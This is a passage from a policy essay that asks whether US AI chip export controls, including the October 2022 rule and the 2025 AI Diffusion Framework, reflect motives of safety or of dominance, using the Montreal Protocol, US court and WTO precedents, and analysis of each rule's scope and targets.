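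Scholars still disagree about what changed DuPont's mind. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the treaty needed political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, mainly credits a network of scientists and officials who influenced both the US government and DuPont. The timing partly supports Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont already had candidate substitutes in the late 1970s and still opposed further regulation, so the hope of selling them can't have been enough by itself. The first scientific warnings weren't enough either, though they were much less certain than the later ones.

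### The China race and the charge of capture

AI companies in the United States have made similar use of the danger from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race with China through almost a decade of lobbying. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety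 tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer accepts that some of the people who describe a race with China believe in it and have legitimate concerns. But in its own examples, companies use the race to support opposite policies, so citing it reveals little about their motives. Anthropic cites China as a reason to withhold chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, found that the moral arguments that win in Washington vary greatly from one administration to the next. The race with China has been an unusually adaptable argument, used for chip controls under Biden and against domestic regulation under Trump.

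Nvidia's opposition fits poorly with the simplest version of Stigler's theory, because the chip industry did not acquire the chip controls for its own benefit; they reduced its sales. American AI developers are more plausible bootleggers, because the controls hold back their Chinese competitors. Their allies in the Biden administration often had other reasons. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind the controls, and describes a widespread belief among policymakers that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. Someone who believed that could have supported the controls for safety, for dominance, or for both.

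Transformer also argues that the race is partly imaginary, noting that China's main plan for its AI economy doesn't mention AGI. If so, the case for hurrying is weaker, but the people who made it weren't necessarily lying. Transformer isn't disinterested either, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organizations that influenced Biden's policy. Transformer discloses this and criticizes the policy anyway, which makes its criticism somewhat more credible.

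Companies that ask for safety rules have been accused of seeking regulatory capture. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Hassabis disagreed and said that discussion of the risks from very capable systems should start early. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and of harming startups by doing so. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

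This is a good answer to the accusation about startups, because a company that wanted to crush startups would hardly back a law that exempted them. It doesn't address chip controls, which Anthropic also supports and which hurt its Chinese rivals while doing Anthropic little harm. OpenAI's record fits Stigler's theory better. It opposed SB 1047 a year after Altman had called for licences, although a company can consistently prefer federal rules to state ones. The accusers also had interests. Meta was giving away the weights of its models and would have suffered from strict licensing, and Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in several technology companies, including xAI. Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain, so that alone is not a reason to dismiss an argument.

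### Would the rule have passed anyway?

American courts have had to decide what to do when someone acts from both a permissible motive and a forbidden one. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to renew teacher Fred Doyle's contract, partly because he had told a radio station about a school memo on how teachers should dress, and partly because he had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected what he told the station as free speech. The Supreme Court ruled that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor. The board could still win if it then showed that it would probably have made the same decision without that factor. The justices didn't want protected speech to make a teacher safer from dismissal than if he had kept quiet.

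When dominance is the suspect motive for an AI restriction, the test is whether the government would have adopted the same restriction for safety alone. Under the strict definition, the safety reason is a pretext if the government would have adopted the restriction without it. The answers to these two questions can combine in surprising ways.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass a chip ban. Some members support the ban only for safety, and some only to keep the country's lead in AI. Others support it for both reasons, and would vote for it if they had only one of them.

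| Which motive would be enough? | Safety only | Lead only | Both reasons | Votes if nobody wanted the lead | Votes if nobody saw a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither by itself | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Only safety | 40 | 10 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| Only dominance | 10 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| Either by itself | 20 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 55 |

Sometimes a ban needs both safety votes and dominance votes to pass. The government then fails the court's test, because the ban would not have passed for safety alone, but safety is not a pretext, because the ban would not have passed without it either. People who ask whether safety is sincere or a pretext seem to be imagining a legislature in which exactly one of the two motives would be enough by itself, where the two tests agree. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, the Montreal Protocol needed both motives, so an American who said it was about ozone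 and a European who said it was about markets would each have named something necessary to it.

If either motive would be enough, the government passes the court's test, but safety counts as a pretext under the strict definition because the ban would have passed without it. That is an odd description of a ban when 55 of its 75 supporters sincerely fear the danger. The same problem arises when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, meet and burn it down. Without one of them, the other would still have destroyed it, so asking what would have happened without each fire implies that neither was a cause. Similarly, if critics prove that Washington would have restricted chips just to stay ahead, they haven't shown that it wouldn't have done so for safety, and defenders who prove that safety was enough haven't ruled out the wish to stay ahead.

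The test is even harder to apply to real rules because their content is negotiable. The school board only had to decide whether to keep Doyle, but a legislature without its lead-seeking members might still pass a different rule, such as a testing requirement for every developer. Without the coal industry as an ally, environmental groups might have got a limit on emissions instead of a scrubber requirement. So it is often better to test one provision at a time, asking whether people who cared only about safety would have wanted a particular exemption or threshold.

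Courts can order a school board to hand over its records and testify under oath. Nobody can compel a foreign commerce ministry to do the same, so outsiders have to infer its motives from what it does.

### Soundness and trust

The case for ignoring motives altogether is strong. Chlorine destroys ozone whether or not DuPont makes a profit, and a country that had rejected the treaty out of suspicion would have helped expose its own people to more ultraviolet radiation. States that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also have mixed motives, but that doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. Good motives don't guarantee good rules, either. Yandle describes how US regulators had carmakers install catalytic converters to reduce pollution. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so some drivers used leaded petrol and ruined the converters. By his account, even a slight change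 to the engines would have led to lower emissions.

On this view, a late entrant should ask what a restricted model or chip can do, who might misuse it and whether the restriction would help. That is the right way to judge a restriction, but the late entrant may be unable to do it alone because incumbents hold much of the evidence. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and governments keep their intelligence secret. The incumbents' motives therefore affect how far to trust what they report. DuPont stressed the uncertainty of the science while it was defending CFCs. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stressed the risks of delay, and in 1991 its executives used new findings to urge the US government to move faster. The science had become stronger, but DuPont's emphasis also changed to suit its business.

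Motives also help to predict what a restrictor will do next. After deciding to stop making CFCs, DuPont defended HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone but still do some. This would have surprised anyone who took the CFC decision as pure environmentalism. The company had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs. It also had an environmental argument that without them many users would keep their CFC equipment for longer. But governments' positions followed their companies' interests as well. Falkner describes how ICI put more of its effort into substitutes that contain no chlorine. In the early 1990s most European governments pressed for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, did not lead this one.

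In the invented legislature, an observer who knew the members' motives could predict whether the ban would survive if the danger disappeared, for instance because China accepted verifiable limits on military AI. The ban would lose its majority if neither motive was enough by itself, or if only safety was. It would survive if dominance was enough by itself, and Beijing would then have made concessions without getting the ban lifted. So Beijing has good reason to care about American motives even if it privately thinks the ban is justified today.

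India's problem is more immediate, since American officials have promised not to withdraw access to models once they have granted it. If those officials mainly want safety, they should keep the promise as long as India keeps the models secure. If they mainly want to stay ahead, they still have a reason to keep it while India is a customer, because every country that runs on American systems adds to the American lead. The two motives would lead to different decisions only once Indian companies begin to compete with American ones. Indian officials can therefore rely on the promise for now without knowing the motive behind it, but they would need to know before giving up on building their own models.

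## What does a restriction's scope reveal?

A government can keep its motives private, but it has to publish its export rules so that exporters can obey them. Anyone can then compare what a rule covers with the danger the government cites to justify it.

Suppose a country restricts exports of fertiliser because terrorists make bombs from it. Ammonium nitrate can explode and potash can't. If the rule covers potash too, it is over-inclusive, meaning it covers things that don't pose the stated hazard. If it leaves out a grade of ammonium nitrate that the country's largest chemical company sells abroad, it is also under-inclusive, meaning it leaves out things that do pose the hazard.

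Suppose that covering a product would prevent harm h, hold back the country's rivals by r, and cost the country c, mostly in lost sales. An official who cares only about safety covers the product if h is greater than c. One who cares only about the country's lead covers it if r is greater than c. They agree whenever h and r are both above c or both below it, so most products give no evidence of motive. If the rivals' farmers depend on potash, r may be above c while h is zero, in which case only the official who cares about the lead would cover it. The profitable grade of ammonium nitrate may have h above c and r below it, in which case only the official who cares about safety would cover it.

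Both officials care about the cost c. A gap that spares the country's own exporters is therefore weak evidence against a safety motive, because an official who cared about safety might also accept a small risk to avoid ruining an industry. The evidence is stronger when the government has called the danger grave and the gap protects only a modest profit.

### How trade tribunals read a rule

For decades, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to decide whether governments' rules were really protectionist. In the 1990s, Japan taxed shochu, a local spirit, more lightly than vodka and other spirits that foreign companies wanted to sell there, and the United States, Canada and the European Communities complained. One proposed test was whether the tax had a protective aim as well as a protective effect. In *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate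 Body, ruled against Japan without sorting through the many reasons legislators might have had. It held that a tribunal could usually tell from a tax's design, architecture and "revealing structure" whether it protected domestic producers, and that a large difference in tax could be evidence by itself.

This approach works well for a legislature with mixed motives, because nobody has to find out what each member wanted. It replaces the question of motive with the question of what the law does, so Japan would have lost even if no legislator had meant to protect shochu. A law's structure is good evidence of its effect, but to infer a motive, an observer also needs some reason to think that the officials foresaw the effect and could have avoided it. The shochu case was also easy because there was no hazard to weigh against the protection.

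The WTO is more lenient when a government says its rule protects national security. Its main treaty on trade in goods lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its "essential security interests" during a war or another emergency in international relations. Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The panel's April 2019 report was the first WTO ruling on this exception, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

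The panel, which ruled in Russia's favor, decided for itself that an emergency had existed since 2014. It let Russia define its own security interests, but only in good faith, so that Russia couldn't relabel just any concern as essential security. Good faith also applied to the link between those interests and the restrictions. In a passage quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), the panel required the restrictions to meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning only that they must not be implausible as a way of protecting those interests.

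An economic analysis of the same restrictions, *Separating the Political from the Economic*, found "obvious economic motivations" for them and questioned whether Russia had acted in good faith. If that is right, a measure with a strong commercial motive passed the panel's test. Failing such a test would almost certainly mean that a rule rests on a pretext, but passing is very weak evidence against one, because a government with both motives will usually have a plausible security justification.

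China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on December 12, 2022 (case DS615), claiming that they broke trade rules, including those against discriminating between trading partners and restricting exports. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, a complaint about over-inclusiveness. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR) replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

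Little has happened since China requested consultations, which are the first step in a WTO dispute. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks, and USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the American replies to them, from February 2023, as the latest documents and the case as pending. No panel has compared the controls with their stated purpose. China would have gained little from a ruling anyway, because the United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, and a losing government could appeal to it even though it could no longer hear cases.

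### The American chip rule of October 2022

The rule behind China's complaint is *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. These uses all fall under the hostile-state hazard. The bureau also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is a hazard only to someone who already fears what China would do with the lead.

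To check a chip against the threshold, exporters had to multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had a slower link. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 790,000 A800s and similar H800s that went to China before a ban in 2023.

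Another provision required exporters to get a licence for chips and computer equipment that they knew would go into a supercomputer in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that could do at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

The chipmaking provisions went furthest. The bureau added machines to its control list, mostly for depositing very thin layers of metal. It also required a licence for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was for making advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. These factories made logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller with modern transistor designs, working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Americans needed a licence to help such factories even if the equipment was foreign.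 In most cases the bureau would apply a presumption of refusal.

This is how the coverage compares with each of the three hazards.

| Hazard | Covered, though mostly harmless | Left out, though possibly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Physics simulations, flash-memory factories, chips that run ordinary models | Training outside China, training by Chinese companies on chips they rent abroad |
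| Misuse by criminals | Nearly all lawful Chinese buyers | Criminals anywhere who download a model or use one over the internet |
| Use by a hostile state | Weather forecasting, medical research, storage for phones and laptops | Small targeting systems on ordinary chips, chips with slower links, chips already in China |

The rule fits the first two hazards badly, but that isn't evidence of a pretext, because the bureau hadn't claimed to be preventing them. The poor fit does mean that people who now defend the same controls as protection against rogue AI or terrorists need an additional argument, such as the one about using a lead as time for caution.

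Some parts of the rule fit the hostile-state hazard better than others, and the supercomputer provision fits it well. Weapons designers need long, precise numbers to simulate a nuclear explosion, while developers mostly train AI with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The bureau also named the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, whose Tianhe supercomputers it believed China was using for nuclear weapons work. An official who only wanted to hold back China's AI companies would have had less use for this provision, because the chip threshold already affected those companies.

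Flash memory fits a safety motive worst, because it mainly stores files and most of it ends up in phones, laptops and data centres. The bureau said that advanced chips of all these types have significant military uses, including in missiles, but so do many goods it did not restrict. It added that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests. A defender could argue that once China makes its own chips, no export rule can keep them from its army. But someone who wanted Chinese industry to stay dependent could also have made the bureau's statement.

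The exemptions protected American and allied business, but they also fit the stated hazard reasonably well. Factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries got case-by-case review, while Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of refusal. This fits the hazard because the bureau could hold a foreign owner to its compliance plans. A temporary licence also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing covered chips in China for customers elsewhere, and chips that leave China don't equip its army.

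A less conspicuous exemption is harder to explain by safety alone. The new licence requirement for advanced chips and their technology didn't apply to "deemed exports", which occur when a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The requirement therefore didn't stop a Chinese engineer at an American chip company from continuing to work on designs that the company couldn't send to China. Covering such engineers would have reduced the risk of know-how reaching the Chinese army, but it would have hurt the restrictor, because American companies would have lost some of their staff. The order of June 2026 made no such exemption, but the officials of 2022 may simply have thought that c was too large.

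Some influential supporters of the controls think their scope goes beyond the stated purpose. CSIS says the controls are really about AI and, together with American industrial policy, are meant to push China back "as far as possible" and get the United States to AGI first. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that modern chip controls are meant to slow "an entire technological ecosystem", whereas Cold War controls focused on particular weapons and technologies. He says their main purpose is to maintain American advantages in frontier AI. These descriptions explain the flash-memory provision more easily than the bureau's does. But neither writer was speaking for the bureau, and both wrote later, when the race to AGI had become a far more common topic in Washington.

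Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, points out that the American statute behind the controls explicitly treats economic as well as military considerations as part of national security. An official at the bureau can therefore honestly cite national security while thinking about market share, so the phrase alone doesn't tell us which hazard she had in mind, or whether she had one.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

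The chip threshold matters more than flash memory. It rests on the assumption that computing power, or compute, is a reasonable measure of danger, which Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute in *The LLM Mirage*. They trace the assumption to research showing that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, improve predictably as developers add compute and data. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan then argued that the United States had the most leverage over compute, because few companies make advanced chips and officials can count and license the chips. In Gupta and Reddie's account, policymakers went from the sensible idea that frontier research needs a lot of compute to the much more doubtful idea that compute indicates how easily someone could turn an AI system into a weapon.

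They expect limits on compute to cover some systems that have nothing to do with weapons and to miss some weapons that need hardly any compute. Their best example of such weapons comes from Ukraine, whose army uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of images for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. No limit on large data centres would stop anyone from training or using such a model.

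These examples show that the October 2022 rule left out much of the military AI that armies can already use. But the bureau was also worried about nuclear simulation and the analysis of large amounts of intelligence, which do need powerful computers, so the examples don't show that the rule missed everything important. An official might reasonably restrict only these capabilities because she can't control those that run on ordinary computers.

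Gupta and Reddie also note that Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. This is weaker evidence against compute as a measure, because DeepSeek used H800s, which fell outside the controls due to their slower links. Its success may only show that the bureau set the wrong threshold.

They argue that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so there was no standard for judging a change in the threshold, and companies could turn later arguments about security into arguments about competitiveness. They don't claim that the controls were a cover for commercial interests from the beginning. On their account, a sincere government can write a badly fitting rule because the harm it fears is hard to measure, and people with other motives can then exploit the poor fit.

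Gupta and Reddie would have regulators test what systems can do instead of relying on compute. A chipmaker that wanted an export licence would lend its hardware to independent evaluators, who would check whether it sped up dangerous tasks such as designing toxic molecules or finding software flaws. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could tune their systems to pass the tests and that whoever ran the testing centre would gain power.

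The tests might not make the rules much narrower, either. Nearly any advanced chip would speed up some of the dangerous tasks, and testing it wouldn't show who would use it. Gupta and Reddie's own definition of a weaponised system includes one that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", and they apply it to intelligence analysis and military logistics, so an official who adopted it could justify broad restrictions.

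### The case for a blunt rule

Ammonium nitrate and potash are different substances, so an official can write a rule that covers only one of them. The same data-centre chip is harmless in most uses and dangerous in a few, so the official can only separate the dangerous cases by finding out who will use it and for what. The bureau gave this as its reason for writing a broad rule, saying that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, made it hard to tell what an item was for. It therefore required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories, even when they couldn't determine the exact end use.

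An official who can't tell dangerous chip buyers from harmless ones can have a good reason to refuse both. Suppose she thinks that keeping chips from one weapons programme is worth turning away 50 harmless buyers. She should then refuse everyone if more than one buyer in 51 is dangerous. A rule can therefore be a sincere safety measure even if 98% of the buyers it refuses are harmless. An official who wanted to hold back Chinese industry would write the same rule, so the high proportion of harmless buyers is no evidence for either motive.

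That changes if the official can inspect buyers. Suppose 5% of them are dangerous, and inspections would catch nine out of ten of those without wrongly accusing anyone. Among the buyers who passed, only about one in 190 would be dangerous, well below her limit of one in 51. If inspections were cheap, an official who cared only about safety would sell to everyone who passed. If she had this option and still refused every buyer, her refusal would be evidence of another motive.

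In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security could not reliably inspect buyers in China. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release about the new rules, says that host governments had prevented its officers from checking how buyers used American goods. Under a policy the bureau issued that day, a company would go on a list of unverified buyers if its government held up a check for 60 days, and could go on the much stricter Entity List after another 60. The bureau also took nine companies off the unverified list because they had met its requirements. This part of the package fits a safety motive well, since a buyer could get better treatment by showing that it was harmless. A company that wanted chips above the threshold had no comparable way to qualify and could only apply for a licence that the bureau expected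 to refuse.

The bureau sometimes made exceptions for harmless uses. Several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, including iFlytek and Megvii, could get case-by-case review for goods needed to detect or treat infectious diseases. The bureau made no similar exception for hospitals that wanted advanced chips. But a test kit has few uses besides testing people, whereas a hospital could rent its chips to a weapons laboratory overnight without outsiders noticing.

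The difficulty of identifying users explains why a rule covers harmless buyers along with dangerous ones, but not why it leaves out a product known to be dangerous. Some gaps have other innocent explanations. The small computers in Ukrainian drones, for example, are too common and too cheap for any licensing office to track. The bureau had no such excuse for exempting chips with slower links, because these chips, the A800s, came from a single American company and went to large, well-known buyers. It could have required licenses based on arithmetic speed alone. Instead, its rule let Nvidia keep much of its Chinese business and let Chinese laboratories keep training models.

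But the slower-link gap is also poor evidence of a dominance motive. An official who wanted to keep China's AI companies behind had as much reason to close it as one who feared China's army, and the government closed it a year later. The gap suggests either concern for Nvidia's sales or a misjudgement of how much slow links would matter. Among the October 2022 provisions, the control on flash memory is the best candidate for one that only a wish to stay ahead would explain. The bureau could have left it out without having to identify any users, and it was already controlling the chips and supercomputers that did the calculations it said it feared.

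## What does the choice of targets reveal?

A restriction's targets are the states, firms or people that officials aim it at. The targets can be evidence of motive even when the restriction's scope isn't, because officials who agree about which chips are dangerous may still disagree about who shouldn't have them.

### Whom each official would restrict

An official who feared accidents would restrict developers who test and monitor their systems badly, including any in her own country. She would also want to help foreign developers do better. The United States has given this kind of help with nuclear technology, cooperating on safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Jeffrey Ding studied this cooperation and found that sharing the more complex technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets (reported in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance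 Research*).

Someone more worried about criminals would restrict laboratories that guard their weights badly, data centres that rent to anyone, and countries where smugglers resell chips. Some of these countries may be close allies.

| What the official wants to prevent | Whom she would restrict | A case that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Careless developers anywhere | A careless laboratory at home |
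| Misuse by criminals | Anyone who secures weights or chips badly | An ally with leaky data centres |
| Use by a hostile state | Hostile governments, their companies and middlemen | An enemy with no AI industry |
| Loss of her country's lead | Anyone who could catch up | A friend with a strong AI industry |

An official who fears hostile states and one who wants dominance will target nearly the same countries, because a more capable enemy is a greater threat to both security and America's lead in AI. They will disagree about weak enemies and strong friends. North Korea could use a few thousand chips for hacking without ever competing with American AI companies, so only the official who fears hostile states has a reason to restrict it. A friendly country with excellent laboratories would worry only the official who wants dominance.

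*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. China is therefore the only country that could soon overtake the United States, and it is also the one American officials fear most, so singling it out for restrictions is almost no evidence for either motive. How American officials treat countries that are not both feared and close competitors is better evidence.

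Another difficulty is that officials may come to see a country as hostile because it is catching up. Global Times makes roughly this accusation. To answer it, we would need a measure of hostility fixed before the competition began, much as Koopmans needed rainfall to vary independently of what buyers wanted.

### The favoured eighteen

The Biden administration sorted nearly the whole world into three groups when it published the AI Diffusion Framework on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the official reasons. The bureau expected better models to help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons, and to support cyber-attacks, foreign militaries and mass surveillance, so it was concerned about criminals as well as hostile states. It also quoted the export-control statute on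 the need for American technological leadership. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes similarly mixed grounds for the framework's exceptions, which covered sales with a low risk of diversion to other users and sales that would serve American interests, "including technological leadership".

The full rule, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), put 18 places in the top group with the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could buy any number of advanced chips without a licence if both it and its headquarters were located in these places.

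Buyers in these places only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. The places weren't chosen for the security of their data centres, so the operator of a badly guarded data centre in Belgium could buy chips more easily than the operator of a well-guarded one in Portugal.

Formal alliances don't explain the list either. Ireland is militarily neutral and Taiwan has no defence treaty with Washington, but both were on it. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were not, including Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states. Usefulness to Washington explains the list somewhat better. Washington needed the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, and it shares intelligence closely with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United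 Kingdom. But this explanation is a guess from the names on the list, and it doesn't account for Spain and a few others.

The list is good evidence against one version of the dominance motive, the wish to stay ahead of everyone. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea were among the countries best placed to develop competitive AI. An official with that motive would have capped their chip purchases first, and would hardly have let the French company Mistral buy as many chips as it could afford.

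One provision suggests a dominance motive. Companies from the top group could apply for a "universal" authorization to build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. These limits could address the risk that a foreign government would seize a large data centre. But American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which limited what they could build even in Norway or Japan, where American officials had decided that buyers needed no licence. Officials can inspect and protect a data centre more easily at home than abroad, but that is a weak reason to restrict a site in Norway that met the same security standards. A wish to keep the industry in America explains the requirement better.

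### The capped majority

Most of the world was in the middle group. The bureau would normally approve sales to each of these countries until its chips totalled 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further sales. Points were calculated as speed times number length, as in the bureau's October 2022 rules. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could get up to twice as much, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equates to 100,000 of the advanced chips of the time. The ordinary cap was therefore about 50,000 chips. Each buyer could also import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

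India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic cap as Luxembourg. If the bureau had set the caps by diversion risk, a country with active smugglers would have got a lower cap than one with honest customs officers. A uniform cap reflects neither risk nor need, though the bureau may have chosen it simply because it is easy to administer.

The cap also wouldn't have stopped a country from training a powerful model. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 50,000 of them together would have performed 10^26 operations, the framework's initial threshold for controlling a model's weights, in about 58 days. The cap would have done more to stop a country from keeping up with American companies once they had several hundred thousand chips each. Both someone who wanted to stay ahead and someone who thought that each new generation of models was more dangerous than the previous one would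 value that.

Security mattered much more for individual companies. A company in a capped country could apply to become a "national validated end user" there. If the bureau approved, the company could install up to about 320,000 chips in that country by 2027, and these would not count towards the national cap. The security conditions required an outside assessor to certify the data centre every year. Server rooms couldn't have windows, and the site needed either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to a controlled model's weights, so that nobody could copy them out unnoticed.

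The best evidence for a safety motive in the framework is that a company in Portugal or India could get more than six times its country's basic cap by protecting itself better against theft. An official who only wanted to keep those countries behind would not have offered this. The October 2022 rule had offered Chinese companies nothing similar.

Other conditions are more ambiguous. An approved company had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Such equipment might contain backdoors for Chinese intelligence, but the condition also kept Huawei out of the world's largest new data centres. An official worried about spying would have written it, and so would one worried about American sales. The company's government also needed an arrangement with Washington, and if either government withdrew, the company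 could lose its approval no matter how good its security was.

The restrictions on training fit security practice worst. Without the bureau's permission, a validated company could not train a model above the weights threshold in a capped country, or rent chips for that purpose to a company with its headquarters there, even if its data centers had guards and windowless rooms. The safety argument would be that each extra place with frontier weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. To use invented numbers, if thieves had an independent 2% chance of succeeding at each place, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18% with ten places and 33% with 20. But an extra place in Belgium would add as much risk as an equally secure one in Poland, and the framework treated them differently.

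Critics also question how much diversion the caps would have prevented. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that no Chinese company with military links would use foreign cloud services for sensitive data, because no government would allow it. If that is right, the Chinese customers of a Malaysian data centre are mostly ordinary companies, and cutting them off slows Chinese AI more than it weakens the Chinese army. The argument is weaker for smuggled chips, which an army can install in its own buildings. It also depends on commercial models trained abroad not being put to military use later in China, and supporters of the controls believe they would be.

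### The refused

The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau would refuse licenses by default for these places and for companies headquartered there, wherever the companies operated. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were in this group, but so were Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic. None of the last three will threaten America's lead in AI, and the bureau, which used an existing list, probably didn't think much about their AI plans.

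The list is more useful as evidence because China's place on it can't be a result of the AI race. The United States stopped selling arms to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, when nobody in Washington regarded China as a competitor in AI. This partly answers the worry that officials only call China hostile because it is catching up. But the officials of 2025 could have chosen a different list, and they knew that this one would put China in the bottom group.

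The White House also wanted to stop countries of concern from training advanced systems on chips sold abroad, while still letting them use such chips for general purposes "from telecommunications to banking". A government trying to damage the Chinese economy in general would not have distinguished between these uses, but one that only wanted to stay ahead in AI might well have.

### Weights that anyone can copy

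The bureau required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, anywhere in the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control initially applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies from the top group could get an exception if they stored the weights securely and outside the arms-embargoed countries. The bureau would by default refuse licences for recipients from elsewhere.

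The framework did not restrict published weights. It also exempted any closed model that was weaker than the best open one, even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. If a company released a better open model, the threshold for closed models would rise to match.

The framework exempted open models and closed models weaker than the best open one. The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense under any of the motives, because guarding a model is pointless when a better one is free, whether the aim is to prevent harm or to protect a lead. The exemption for open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because criminals don't have to steal an open model. If a company had published a model far more dangerous than any existing one, the framework would not have stopped it, and would then have relaxed the control on its competitors' models too.

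The bureau's choice not to restrict published weights doesn't show that it wanted dominance. Publishing weights gives them to Chinese laboratories too, so an official who cared only about America's lead would also have wanted to stop American companies from doing it. American export rules had exempted published information for decades, partly because the Constitution protects speech, and the bureau may just have wanted to avoid a legal fight it expected to lose.

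### Complaints and withdrawal

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. It was worried about limits on some of its member states and argued that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the Union's 27 members were in the top group, although goods normally move freely among all of them. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, also protested. Like Macron in 2026, the Commission and Poland could accept that China was dangerous and still ask why that justified limits on them.

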